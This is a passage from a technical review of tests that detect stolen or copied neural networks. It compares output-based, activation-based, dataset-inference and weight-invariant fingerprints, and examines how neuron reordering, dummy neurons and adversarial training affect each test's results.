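| Random photographs | 48% | 71% | 46% | 7% | 6% |
| Zest (variations of each picture) | 78% | 86% | 74% | 38% | 29% |
| SAC (correlations between outputs) | 100% | 92% | 81% | 59% | 100% |
| Shared mistakes | 100% | 91% | 78% | 46% | 92% |

The first two columns show derived copies and the last three show extracted ones. In the last column, the copier also trained the new model to resist adversarial examples. Zest normally uses at least 1,000 queries, so the limit of 100 puts it at a disadvantage.

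A test that flagged models at random would catch 5% of copies at this false-alarm rate. On copies trained on labels, random photographs and IPGuard both did little better than that, and IPGuard did worse on the adversarially trained copies. Yet IPGuard was one of the two best tests on pruned copies, so good results on altered copies of the weights don't show that a test will detect extraction. Godinot and colleagues regard the two as different problems, partly because extraction takes the copier more effort for the same accuracy.

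Every test was worse at detecting copies trained on labels than copies trained on probabilities. A copier who sees that the victim model gives a picture 51% for cat and 49% for dog learns that the picture is close to the decision boundary, which the label "cat" alone wouldn't show. Chen and colleagues tested only copies trained on full probabilities, which are the easier ones to detect.

### Why shared mistakes survive

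The two tests that did best on extracted copies, SAC and the shared-mistakes baseline, both use unaltered photographs that the victim model misclassifies.

A victim model that is 90% accurate will mislabel about 5,000 of 50,000 ordinary pictures. The copier can't tell which labels are wrong without labelling the pictures independently, which is much of the work that extraction is meant to avoid, so the new network learns from the mistakes as well as the correct answers. If the victim model often mislabels badly lit frogs as birds, the copier's training data will contain the same error, and the copy is likely to make it on badly lit frogs it hasn't seen.

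Boundary points are less likely to survive extraction. Few ordinary queries come near such a point, so the copy's boundary may well fall on the other side of it. Adversarial training makes this more likely by teaching the copy to keep its label when a picture changes slightly. It is less likely to change the copy's answer on the badly lit frog, because that picture hasn't been altered and is still labeled a bird in the copier's data.

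Artificial pictures can still work if the owner uses sample copies to select them, as with conferrable examples and IrisFP, the boundary-based test from Geng and colleagues.

The results for SAC and the shared-mistakes baseline may also be too favourable. Godinot and colleagues measured how often the suspect model's answer differed from the victim model's on pictures that the victim model got wrong. This quantity separated copies from unrelated models well in SACBench, but the two groups overlapped heavily in ModelReuse. SACBench comes from the researchers who proposed SAC, and its copies and unrelated models happen to differ in the way that SAC measures. Its models also vary less than those in ModelReuse, which can make a test look more reliable than it is.

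This affects the last column of the table, because only SACBench contains adversarially trained copies. SAC's 100% and the baseline's 92% therefore come only from the benchmark that suits them, while the lower figures for ordinary label copies also include ModelReuse. For this reason, SAC's increase from 59% to 100% isn't evidence that adversarial training makes a copy easier to catch. Shared mistakes are also an advantage outside SACBench. Across all kinds of copies in ModelReuse, the baseline matched the best published tests on dog breeds and beat them on flowers.

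### Looking for traces of the training data

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) reasoned in *Dataset Inference* that every copy of a model, however the copier made it, contains some information from the victim model's training data. The owner knows which private examples are in that data, so dataset inference checks whether the suspect model treats them differently from similar examples that the victim model never saw, rather than comparing the two models' answers.

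Training tends to push the decision boundary away from training examples, so they are expected to have a larger margin, meaning distance to the boundary, than unseen examples. Maini and colleagues show this with a simple linear classifier for two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one part that indicates its class and D further numbers that are random noise with variance σ². Training adds every example, multiplied by its class, to the weights. When the classifier scores a training example again, the example's noise is multiplied by the same noise already added to the weights, which raises the margin by Dσ² on average. The noise in an unseen example adds nothing to the margin on average.

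With 50,000 training pictures and 900 noise values, the average gap is 900σ², while the margins of individual pictures have a standard deviation of about 6,700σ². A test of whether a model trained on one particular picture is therefore little better than guessing. Averaging over many pictures reduces the variation but leaves the gap unchanged.

For a neural network, the procedure has four steps:

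1. Measure how far each private and each public picture is from the victim model's boundary, in several ways, to get a list of 30 distances per picture.
2. Train a small network to tell from these distances whether a picture is private.
3. Measure the same distances in the suspect model for a few private and public pictures, and score them with the small network.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the two groups' average scores differ. If they do, the verdict is "stolen". Otherwise it is "inconclusive", never "innocent".

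The white-box version, MinGD, uses the suspect model's gradients to look for the smallest change that moves a picture into each of the other classes. It needs access to the model's internals but doesn't compare activations. The black-box version, Blind Walk, moves each picture in a random direction until its label changes, and measures the distance. It repeats this 30 times with three kinds of noise, and needs only the suspect model's labels.

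Maini and colleagues made extracted copies of a CIFAR-10 model by training a smaller network on the victim model's answers to 500,000 unlabelled pictures. The table shows the order of magnitude of the p-values with ten private pictures. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model treated both groups alike, so smaller values are stronger evidence of theft.

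| Suspect model | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | CIFAR-100, white-box | CIFAR-100, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model itself | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Fine-tuned copy | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Extracted copy, full outputs | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |
| Extracted copy, labels only | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |
| Unrelated model | 1 | 0.675 | 0.545 | 1 |

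On CIFAR-10, dataset inference detected copies trained on the original's labels about as easily as copies trained on its full outputs. On CIFAR-100, ten pictures were too few for Blind Walk. Using gradients, which requires white-box access, cut the number of private pictures needed to detect a copy trained on full outputs from 40 to 20, but Blind Walk worked better for fine-tuned copies. Maini and colleagues suggest that gradient searches are numerically unstable, and that the smallest possible change is less informative about a model than the typical distance in a random direction.

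The black-box version can take many queries compared with other output tests, up to 30,000 to measure 100 pictures. Each picture also reveals part of the owner's private data to the suspect model's operator.

A positive result in dataset inference also means something different from one in DeepJudge. Maini and colleagues trained a network with a different architecture from scratch on the owner's CIFAR-10 data, and the black-box test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. This counts as theft under dataset inference because the network was trained on private data. Chen and colleagues would have counted the same network as independent, because it was made without the victim model's weights or answers. Dataset inference can therefore support a claim of copying only if nobody else could have obtained the data legitimately.

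### Accusing models trained on similar data

Keeping the training data private does not prevent dataset inference from wrongly reporting theft. In *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features* (2021), dataset inference wrongly reported theft in every case when applied to networks with different architectures and different training data. The paper's explanation is that models can learn similar features from different datasets. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) split CIFAR-10 into two random halves and trained one model on each. Dataset inference reported with high confidence that the second model was stolen from the first.

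Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, repeated the split five times and looked for the cause. They noticed that the original unrelated model was trained on the same public pictures that Maini and colleagues used to train the small scoring network. A model trained on the public pictures will keep its boundary away from them rather than from the private pictures, which makes it unusually easy to recognise as not a copy.

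In their own version, the independent model had seen neither the private nor the public pictures, so it should have responded to both groups alike. But on CIFAR-10, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁸ with only ten private pictures. On CIFAR-100 it was about 10⁻², which is much weaker evidence of copying but still a false positive at the usual 5% level. Using more pictures made the problem worse, because it lowered the p-values for the independent model as well as the real copy. Training the scoring network on more data or making it larger didn't help. Szyller and colleagues describe the problem as open.

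They also offer two theoretical arguments. The first concerns the linear classifier, for which the original guarantee assumed that the owner would use all the private data in the test. If the owner uses only k of m private examples, and sets the threshold halfway between the two expected results, the probability of accusing an independent model is

1 − Φ( √(kD) / (2√(2m)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the earlier example, with 50,000 training examples and 900 noise values, revealing 50 examples gives a 37% chance of a false accusation. Reducing it to 1% would take about 2,400.

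The second argument is a theorem about neural networks of the same design trained on data from the same source. It bounds the difference between their average margins, which suggests that a test based on margins will fail to tell them apart. Bounds of this type are usually very loose for real networks, so the experiments are better evidence.

Two companies working on the same narrow problem may easily have similar training data. For instance, they might buy separate datasets from one vendor that generates them all in the same way. The p-value alone doesn't protect against a false accusation, because it rules out chance but not a resemblance between datasets. An owner could reduce this risk by first running the test on models trained independently on similar data.

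Dataset inference can also fail to detect theft. When Szyller and colleagues trained a model adversarially on the stolen CIFAR-10 data itself, its accuracy fell from 92% to 86% and the average p-value rose to 0.15, too high to support a claim.

### What hidden layers might still reveal

CKA doesn't depend on neuron positions, so a tester could use it to compare an extracted copy with the victim model even if their architectures differed. No published study appears to have compared the hidden layers of extracted classifiers with those of their victims, using CKA or any other method. It is therefore unknown whether an extracted copy's layers resemble the victim's more than an independent model's layers do.

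There is some reason to expect an extracted copy to resemble the victim model in the last hidden layer. In ResNet-20, each of the ten logits is a weighted sum of that layer's 64 activations. A copy that reproduces the victim model's logits must encode the same ten sums in its last hidden layer, but it need not match the victim model in the other 54 directions or in any earlier layer. A tester should probably look at late layers in an extracted copy, whereas Chen and colleagues recommend early layers for derived copies. However, the tester can already see the part of the last layer that must match in the model's outputs.

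The nearest later work, *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), also compares outputs. It considers a tester who has the suspect model's weights but can only query the candidate teachers, the models whose outputs the suspect may have been trained on. The tester uses the weights to generate artificial images that the suspect model classifies confidently and that produce typical activation statistics in its hidden layers. The tester then sends these images to each candidate teacher and picks the one whose outputs agree best with the suspect model's.

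Shi and colleagues trained teachers with four architectures on CIFAR-10 and distilled each one into students of all four. Their method improved the accuracy of identifying the teacher by 59.6% over the strongest alternative, and by 71.2% on ImageNet. Access to the interior therefore helped in choosing the inputs, though the comparison used only outputs. However, the main task was to choose among known candidates, which is easier than deciding whether a model had a teacher at all. An owner who suspects copying would have the victim model's weights, so could compare hidden layers directly.

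*Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022) comes closer to an activation test. It tests encoders, networks that turn a picture into a long list of numbers for other programs to use, rather than classifying it. The owner fits a statistical model to the lists for part of the training data, then checks whether the lists for the remaining training pictures fit it better than those for unseen pictures. The training pictures fit better for the victim encoder and its stolen copies, but not for an independent encoder. These lists resemble the activations of a classifier's late layers. But someone who queries a classifier never sees its hidden layers, whereas an encoder returns its lists to customers. A copier can therefore train a new encoder to match them.

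## Whether reordering neurons defeats activation tests

DeepJudge's four activation distances rely on a derived copy having its neurons in the same order as the victim model's. But a copier can change that order without data, training or any loss of accuracy. The distances should then fail to detect the copy, even if it is otherwise identical to the victim model.

### Changes that leave every answer the same

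Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons, A and B, which output 3 and 0 for some picture. The next layer computes a cat logit of 2A − B and a dog logit of A + 4B, which come to 6 and 3. Someone copying the classifier puts B first and A second, and swaps the next layer's weights to match. The hidden layer then outputs (0, 3) instead of (3, 0), but the cat logit is still −1 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6, and the dog logit is still 4 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3. The logits stay the same for every picture, because the next layer adds up the same products in a different order.

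The outputs match exactly, so RobD and JSD are both zero, but the activations differ. The first position has gone from 3 to 0 and the second from 0 to 3, so NOD is 3 for each neuron and LOD is √(9 + 9), or about 4.24. With a cut-off of 1, each position is on in one model and off in the other, so NAD is 1, its maximum, for both neurons, and LAD is also 1.

These values follow from Chen and colleagues' formulas. No published experiment appears to have measured DeepJudge's distances on a reordered copy. In a real layer the on-or-off distances would be less extreme, because many neurons are off in both models on any given picture. But a random reordering leaves only one neuron in place on average, whatever the layer's size, so the distances should be about as large as for an independent model.

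DeepJudge's voting rule would then miss the copy, because RobD and JSD would count as votes for copying but the four activation distances would count as votes against. A tester who could see only the outputs would get two votes out of two for copying and correctly identify the copy, so access to the hidden layers makes the test worse in this case.

Skip connections restrict reordering slightly. In a ResNet, they add one layer's feature maps to a later layer's, so the copier has to reorder the linked layers in the same way. The copier can still reorder every hidden layer.

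In many classifiers, neurons can also be rescaled without changing the logits. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change. Neuron A would then output 30 instead of 3, giving it a NOD of 27. Scaling A down by 10 instead would reduce its output to 0.3, which is below the cut-off, so A would count as off under NAD.

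Whether rescaling preserves a network's outputs depends on how its neurons respond to input. *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) studied spiking networks, whose neurons build up a charge and fire when it reaches a threshold. Scaling a layer but not the firing thresholds changed the logits by up to 5.1, because it changed when neurons fired. Scaling the thresholds too left the outputs unchanged.

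### What reordering did to watermarks

The experimental evidence comes from white-box watermarks, which are signatures that an owner reads from particular weights or activations. Like DeepJudge's distances, they depend on neuron order.

Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, tested four watermarking schemes on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 image classifiers. After they reordered the neurons in the watermarked layers, the verification success rate was 0.0% for every scheme.

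Riaño and colleagues found the same in spiking language models. They made 20 watermarked versions of a model with 215 million weights, each with its own 64-bit signature, and required at least 51 matching bits to confirm ownership. All 20 passed, with an average of 59.4 matching bits, and all 20 still passed after fine-tuning. Deleting 90% of the weights ruined the models, but they all still passed. Reordering the neurons did no damage to the models, but it lowered the average to 32.6 bits, about what guessing would give, and none passed.

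### Adding neurons that do nothing

A copier can also change the network's shape. In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) added dummy neurons that do not change the outputs. Some have outgoing weights of zero, some cancel one another out, and others are pairs that together replace one original neuron. Combined with reordering and rescaling, these additions made nine published watermarking schemes perform no better than chance. The attack required no training, data or knowledge of the watermark, and it did not reduce accuracy.

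DeepJudge's activation distances can't be computed for a layer with extra neurons, because some neurons have no counterpart in the other model. *DeepTaster* (2022) describes DeepJudge's protection as dependent on the architecture, including the number of classes. This is right about the hidden layers being compared, which have to match, but it overstates the restriction on classes, since Chen and colleagues tested five-class copies of a ten-class model.

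Developers also change a network's structure for ordinary reasons. *FNF* (2026) cites Solar-10.7B, a language model built from Mistral-7B's weights by increasing the number of layers from 32 to 48. A test that pairs layers by number would have trouble with such a model even if nobody meant to hide its origin.

Yan and colleagues also looked for a defence, and found that a defender could remove the dummy neurons but needed the original watermarked model to recover the watermark. In a test for copying, the owner always has the victim model, so this requirement is easy to meet.

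### Matching neurons by what they respond to

A moved neuron still responds to the same pictures, so a tester can find it by comparing outputs. Suppose that on three pictures the victim model's neuron A outputs 3, 0 and 1, and neuron B outputs 0, 2 and 2. If the suspect model's first neuron outputs 0, 2 and 2 and its second outputs 3, 0 and 1, the tester pairs the first with B and the second with A. All four distances then become zero.

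Comparing the lists by correlation also handles rescaling, because correlation ignores the scale of their values. For a layer of 64 filters, the tester needs only 64 × 64 = 4,096 correlations. A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation without trying every possible order.

Riaño and colleagues matched neurons in this way, using ordinary inputs unrelated to the secret signature. In the large language model, matching restored the average to 59.4 bits, and all 20 signatures passed again. In a smaller model, matching a layer of 128 neurons took about 13 seconds. Matching still worked when the researchers had also fine-tuned or pruned the suspect model, with at most 3.1% of the bits wrong. They then duplicated every neuron and shuffled the resulting 256. Reading the signature without matching gave errors in 56% of the bits, and matching reduced the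 errors to zero. With an unrelated model, 53% of the bits were wrong even after matching, so matching did not create a signature where there was none.

For their image classifiers, Li and colleagues instead designed 160 pictures, each of which drives every neuron in the layer towards an output of either 0 or 2.5, so that each neuron has its own 160-digit binary code. The tester reads the codes from the suspect model and matches each neuron to the closest original code. Using these pictures, the tester can restore more than 97% of the neurons in one layer to their original positions, compared with only 1% using ordinary photographs. Photographs probably work so badly because the code is coarse. Many neurons rarely respond strongly to them, so these neurons would receive almost the same code, although a full list of activations could still distinguish them.

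Li and colleagues calculate that the codes can tolerate errors in up to 40% of their digits. This looks optimistic. Two random codes of 160 digits differ in about 80 places, so 40 badly placed errors (25%) could make a neuron match another's code as well as its own. For ResNet-18, matching raised successful verification from zero to between 95% and 99%, depending on the watermark. When the attacker had also fine-tuned the model, it reached 75% to 90%, and with pruning 74% to 84%. These figures are for pictures optimised on fine-tuned and pruned versions of the model as well as the original. With pictures optimised on the original alone, the figure fell as low as 54%.

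Heavier training could defeat matching altogether, because matching relies on the copied neurons continuing to do roughly what they did before. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) applies a hidden rotation to a language model's internal values to keep users' text private, then fine-tunes the model at a high learning rate. One method of aligning the fine-tuned weights with the originals failed quickly, and another declined to near-random performance as fine-tuning continued. The experiment suggests a limit to matching, although those methods matched weights rather than responses to inputs, and a rotation is harder to undo than a reordering.

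### What matching does to independent models

Matching neurons also brings independent models closer to the victim model. Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues (2023) found in *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting* that separately trained classifiers learned similar features in the same layers but at different positions. Rearranging one network's neurons to fit another's significantly reduced the mismatch, but less so in large and middle layers.

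The thresholds that Chen and colleagues published therefore can't be used after matching. They come from independent models whose neurons were in an unrelated order, which added to their distance from the victim model. If the owner matches only the suspect model's neurons and keeps the old thresholds, an innocent model could fall below them. The owner has to match every independent model too and measure the distances again.

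Cretu and colleagues also found that the mismatch comes mainly from the random weights at the start of training. Networks that started from the same random weights stayed closely aligned, even when they were trained on separate datasets drawn from the same source. A close match by position is therefore weaker evidence that one developer copied the other's trained weights if both used public code that always starts from the same random weights.

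### Measures that ignore order

A tester can avoid matching neurons by using a measure that doesn't depend on their order, such as CKA, the similarity score REEF uses, or the Euclidean length of a layer's activation vector. In the first example, that length is 3 for both (3, 0) and (0, 3).

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes TrFP, an activation test for language models based on such lengths. TrFP measures how far each layer moves the activations relative to their length before that layer, how this changes from one layer to the next, and how far the activations have moved since the start. The tester compares the resulting profiles for 200 texts.

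Tang and colleagues compared TrFP with several older tests, including HuRef, which has two versions. PCS compares all the weights position by position, and ICS compares products of weights. The first two columns of scores in the table are for models with everything reordered, and a score of 1 means a perfect match with the original. The last two columns come from a separate experiment on 56 models, which used a threshold of 0.5 for every test.

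| Test | What it compares | Qwen2.5-7B, reordered | Llama-3.1-8B, reordered | Related pairs detected | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef (PCS) | weights by position | 0.094 | 0.043 | 91.7% | 100% |
| HuRef (ICS) | products of weights | 1.000 | 1.000 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | activations, using CKA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% | 0% |
| TrFP | changes between layers | 0.997 | 0.997 | 100% | 100% |

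Only PCS, which depends on neuron position, failed on the reordered models. REEF detected the reordered copies, but at this threshold it also flagged every unrelated pair, so it couldn't tell the two apart. TrFP made no errors in the second experiment, so an activation test can ignore neuron order and still distinguish copies from unrelated models, at least among these models.

Reordered neurons are easier for REEF and TrFP to handle than they would be for a test on a classifier, because both methods use the values that pass between a language model's blocks, and reordering the neurons inside a block doesn't change those values. Testing whether a measure ignores order requires reordering the values themselves. When Tang and colleagues did this, REEF still scored at least 0.9998.

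Rescaling individual neurons in a ReLU classifier can change both CKA and length. A change of scale leaves CKA unchanged only if it is the same for the whole layer. In the earlier CKA example, the victim layer's activations were (1, 1) for the cat, (1, −1) for the dog and (−2, 0) for the ship. Multiplying the second neuron's activations by 10 lowers the CKA between the old and new layers from 1 to about 0.34, although the network's answers don't change. Dividing every neuron's activations by their standard deviation in both models restores the score to 1.

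Dummy neurons are harder to deal with. A neuron that doesn't affect later layers can have activations as large or as varied as the copier chooses, and CKA includes those activations in its comparison.

Outside language models, *COPYCOP* (2026) tests networks that process graphs, such as maps of who knows whom. Rotating the output embeddings, rescaling them or projecting them into more dimensions changed none of its decisions across 14 datasets. But those embeddings are outputs, so the result is only indirect evidence about hidden layers.

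### Quantities that stay fixed in the weights

A tester who has the weights can compute quantities that reordering and rescaling don't change. Suppose neuron A has an incoming weight of 5 and an outgoing weight of 2, and neuron B has 1 and 4. Multiplying each neuron's two weights and adding the products gives 10 + 4 = 14. The total is still 14 if the neurons are swapped (4 + 10), or if A's incoming weight is multiplied by ten and its outgoing weight divided by ten (50 × 0.2 + 4). For a whole layer, the equivalent of this total is the product of the incoming and outgoing weight matrices.

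The best-developed tests of this kind use the attention layers of language models, where two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine how much each token draws on the others. Changes to these matrices that cancel out in the model's calculations also cancel out in the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns.

A copier may also reorder the values that pass between layers, which shuffles the rows and columns of the product. HuRef's ICS multiplies the product on both sides by the model's own numerical representations of selected tokens, which must follow the same new order. Spectral signatures instead use the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches space along perpendicular directions. Reordering the rows and columns doesn't change these values. For example, a matrix that triples one direction and leaves the other unchanged has singular values of 3 and 1.

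GhostSpec, the spectral test from Wang and colleagues, uses the singular values of two such products in each layer. On a reordered Llama-2-7B, its two versions scored 1.000 and 0.976, and no pair in the results table scored higher on the second version. PCS scored 0.386. When the attention weights were rotated and rescaled, GhostSpec's scores were the same and PCS scored 0.597. The rotation and rescaling are a better test of GhostSpec than the reordering, because Wang and colleagues reordered only the feed-forward layers and GhostSpec uses only the attention layers.

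In a more demanding check, *SELF* reordered the values passing through the whole of another language model, OPT-1.3B. This changed the query and key weights by a total of about five million, but changed no logit by more than 0.0001. SELF's fingerprint, which combines singular values with eigenvalues (a related quantity for square matrices), moved by 0.0049, far below the threshold of 24 for calling a model unrelated.

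Quantities that reordering leaves unchanged can still change with training, so a test's result also depends on which quantity it uses. CodeLlama-7B and Llemma-7B are versions of Llama-2-7B that their developers trained on at least 500 billion more tokens. Tang and colleagues measured an ICS score of less than 0.02 for each, so that version of HuRef detected neither. Their PCS scores were 0.53 and 0.51, just above the threshold of 0.5, and their REEF scores were both above 0.99. The SELF distance was about 13 for both, within its threshold.

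The arithmetic of these products also applies to classifiers, but the published results for HuRef, REEF, GhostSpec, SELF and TrFP under reordering are all for language models. For image classifiers, the direct evidence is about recovering watermarks after reordering.

### What an activation test must include

To survive reordering, an activation test on a classifier has to match neurons between the two models or use a measure that ignores their order. It also has to put each neuron's activations on a common scale and allow some of the suspect model's neurons to have no match. A tester who matches neurons should do so on one set of pictures and measure the distances on another. Otherwise the matching will favour neurons that happen to respond similarly to the pictures used to measure the distances.

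DeepJudge's decision rule also needs to change. An independent model would almost never have both RobD and JSD at zero, so a suspect model with identical outputs and very different activations is much more likely to be a rearranged copy than an independent model. Under the current voting rule, however, each of the four activation distances counts as evidence that the suspect is independent.

These additions take the owner little effort, but nobody has published results for DeepJudge with them. DeepJudge's widest margins between copies and independent models came from comparing neurons by position. Some of that margin will disappear once the tester also matches neurons in the independent models, and nobody knows how much would remain.

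## Attackers who know how the test works

Reordering a stolen classifier's neurons defeats any test that compares neurons by position, but it leaves the outputs unchanged, so an output test still catches the copy. A copier willing to train the copy further can try to change the outputs too. An adaptive attacker knows how a copy will be tested and modifies it to get past the detection thresholds without losing much accuracy.

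How hard it is to evade the test depends on what the attacker knows. Tang and colleagues assume that the method is public and only the owner's test inputs are secret, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography. In 2021, Chen and colleagues also considered the worse case, in which the test inputs have leaked.

### Three altered copies of one classifier

Chen and colleagues started from their usual CIFAR-10 victim model, a ResNet-20 with 84.8% accuracy, and altered the stolen weights in three ways:

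- Exposed output inputs: the attacker had DeepJudge's adversarial examples and fine-tuned the copy on them, with their correct labels, alongside ordinary pictures.
- Adversarial training: the attacker knew only that DeepJudge uses adversarial examples. Using a fifth of the original training data, the attacker trained the copy to resist such examples in general.
- Exposed activation inputs: the attacker had the pictures that DeepJudge makes for individual neurons. These have no correct labels, so the attacker used the victim model's predictions as labels and fine-tuned in a similar way.

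The table gives the average results. An asterisk marks a distance above its threshold, which counts against copying.

| | Threshold | Exposed output inputs | Adversarial training | Exposed activation inputs | Independent, same training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobD (outputs) | 0.816 | 0.985* | 0.939* | 0.519 | 0.920* |
| JSD (outputs) | 0.537 | 0.665* | 0.637* | 0.372 | 0.603* |
| NOD (activations) | 1.79 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 3.11* | 3.09* |
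| NAD (activations) | 6.14 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 1.94 | 10.94* |
| LOD (activations) | 6.89 | 1.12 | 1.89 | 11.62* | 11.85* |
| LAD (activations) | 3.01 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.89 | 5.41* |
| Accuracy | | 81.4% | 74.5% | 71.9% | 84.2% |

Fine-tuning on the exposed adversarial examples defeated both output distances but none of the activation distances. The copy lost only 3.4 points of accuracy, less than the average loss when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all layers without trying to evade a test. Its activation distances were between 7% and 21% of their thresholds, so the hidden layers had barely changed.

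Adversarial training had the same effect on the votes without any leaked inputs, but it lowered accuracy by about ten points. The activation distances rose to between 13% and 38% of their thresholds, still well short of changing a vote.

The attack on the hidden layers raised the raw distances, NOD and LOD, to about the level of an independent model, but the on-or-off distances, NAD and LAD, stayed below their thresholds and so still indicated copying. Many neurons had evidently changed how strongly they responded without switching on or off. Both output distances also indicated copying, and the copy had lost 12.9 points of accuracy.

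The copy that had trained on the exposed adversarial examples got 98.5% of them right, while independent models averaged about 92%, with a standard deviation of about two points. The copy therefore resembled the victim model less than an unrelated classifier normally does. DeepJudge counts only small distances as evidence of copying, so it takes this result as evidence that the model is not a copy. An owner might reasonably find the high score odd, although a developer who had honestly trained a model to resist adversarial examples could get a similar one.

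### Counting the votes by access

Chen and colleagues report that DeepJudge correctly identified all three copies. This is true of the combined test, but the result changes with what the tester can see:

| Altered copy | Outputs alone | Activations alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed output inputs | 0 of 2, not a copy | 4 of 4, copy | 4 of 6, copy |
| Adversarial training | 0 of 2, not a copy | 4 of 4, copy | 4 of 6, copy |
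| Exposed activation inputs | 2 of 2, copy | 2 of 4, not a copy | 4 of 6, copy |

A verdict of copying requires more than half the votes, so the tie in the last row clears the suspect model. Testing outputs alone misses two of the three copies, and testing activations alone misses the third, so neither kind of test is sufficient by itself.

The combined test caught each copy with the minimum of four votes, so any of them would have escaped detection if its attacker had defeated one more distance. None of these attackers targeted outputs and activations together. An attacker could do so by training the copy adversarially and then reordering its neurons. Going by DeepJudge's formulas, such a copy should receive no votes while losing the same ten points of accuracy.

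With the same measurements, an owner could catch all three copies by instead treating a majority among either the output distances or the activation distances as grounds for suspicion. This rule would also catch a copy with reordered neurons and unchanged outputs, but an innocent model would have two chances to be flagged instead of one.

### Replacing the test inputs

To counter leaked inputs, Chen and colleagues generated new adversarial examples from different photographs, and RobD again separated the fine-tuned copies from independent models. The copies had evidently memorised the correct labels for particular pictures without moving their decision boundaries much elsewhere. The owner has the advantage here because making a set of adversarial examples for this model takes a few seconds, much less than another round of fine-tuning.

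The evidence for the recovery is a ROC curve for RobD, which shows that the copies were closer to the victim model than independent models were. But a tester who sees only outputs also needs JSD to vote for copying, since one vote out of two is a tie. Chen and colleagues don't report whether JSD recovered too.

New test inputs of the same kind don't solve the problem of adversarial training, because an adversarially trained copy doesn't rely on knowing the old inputs to evade detection. Chen and colleagues instead changed the seeds, which are the photographs from which the test inputs are made. DeepJudge normally picks seeds that the victim model classifies confidently, with confidence measured as the sum of the squared probabilities. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 score about 0.96, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 score 0.42. When Chen and colleagues used the lowest-scoring photographs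 as seeds, RobD became effective again against the adversarially trained copies.

They attribute this to the fixed limit on how far each adversarial example may differ from its seed. Adversarial training pushes the copy's boundary away from typical pictures, so an example that starts far from the boundary no longer reaches it. A low-confidence photograph starts close to the boundary, so the same small change can still move it across.

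This is plausible, but independent models are also more likely to get ambiguous photographs wrong, which lowers their RobD and makes them look more like copies. The owner would have to measure independent models again with the new seeds before setting a threshold. Chen and colleagues also did not test an attacker who expected low-confidence seeds and trained accordingly.

The same 2021 experiments also tested IPGuard, which compares labels at points near the victim model's boundary, against similar attacks. Fine-tuning on its exposed points reduced the matching rate from 100% to 1.2%, and adversarial training reduced it to 4.2%. Independent models matched on 2.2% to 3.1% of the points, so neither copy stood out clearly. A watermark stored in the weights survived adversarial training much better, with only 4.0% of its bits wrong afterwards. An attacker who knew the watermark could remove it,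 but the model's accuracy then fell from 83.8% to 71.2%. Attacks on a model's interior consistently reduced its accuracy more than attacks on its outputs.

### Later output tests and adversarial training

Yang and colleagues re-tested seven output tests in March 2026 on derived copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 20 copies for each kind of alteration and 120 independent models. The table shows the AUC for fine-tuned copies and for adversarially trained ones:

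| Test | What the tester sends | Fine-tuned | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | adversarial examples at a calculated distance from the boundary | 0.979 | 0.983 |
| ADV-TRA | chains of altered pictures that cross several boundaries | 0.923 | 0.742 |
| UAP | pictures with one alteration that works on many of them | 0.868 | 0.783 |
| AKH | pictures the victim model misclassifies | 0.848 | 0.627 |
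| GMFIP | pictures from a specially trained generator | 0.779 | 0.711 |
| IPGuard | points near the boundary | 0.741 | 0.616 |
| MarginFinger | generated pictures at a controlled distance from the boundary | 0.658 | 0.672 |

Five of the seven did clearly worse on adversarially trained copies. The drop for misclassified pictures is surprising because the shared-mistakes test caught 92% of adversarially trained copies in Godinot and colleagues' benchmarks. But those were extracted copies, which had learned the victim model's mistakes from its answers. Someone who adversarially trains stolen weights will probably use correct labels, which would remove many of those mistakes.

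AnaFP, Yang and colleagues' own method, was the exception. It finds the smallest change δ that moves a confidently classified photograph across the victim model's boundary, then multiplies that change by a stretch factor τ, so that the picture lands some way beyond. The factor has to satisfy

1 + 2ε / (c‖δ‖) < τ < m / (2L‖δ‖),

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The lower limit protects against missed copies. At the stretched point, the new class leads the old one by roughly c(τ − 1)‖δ‖, where c is how steeply the lead grows beyond the boundary. If altering the copy can shift any logit by up to ε, the leader may lose ε and its rival may gain ε, so the lead has to be more than 2ε.

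The upper limit keeps independent models from being mistaken for copies. An independent model's logit for the photograph's correct class starts at least m above its other logits, and L limits how fast the logits can change. Over a distance of τ‖δ‖, this gap can shrink by at most 2Lτ‖δ‖. As long as that is less than m, the model keeps the original label and doesn't match the victim model.

Suppose ‖δ‖ is 0.5, ε is 0.3, c is 4, m is 6 and L is 3. The factor must then lie between 1.3 and 2. At 1.65, the victim model's lead is about 1.3, comfortably more than the 0.6 that a copy could lose. An independent model's lead of 6 falls by at most 4.95.

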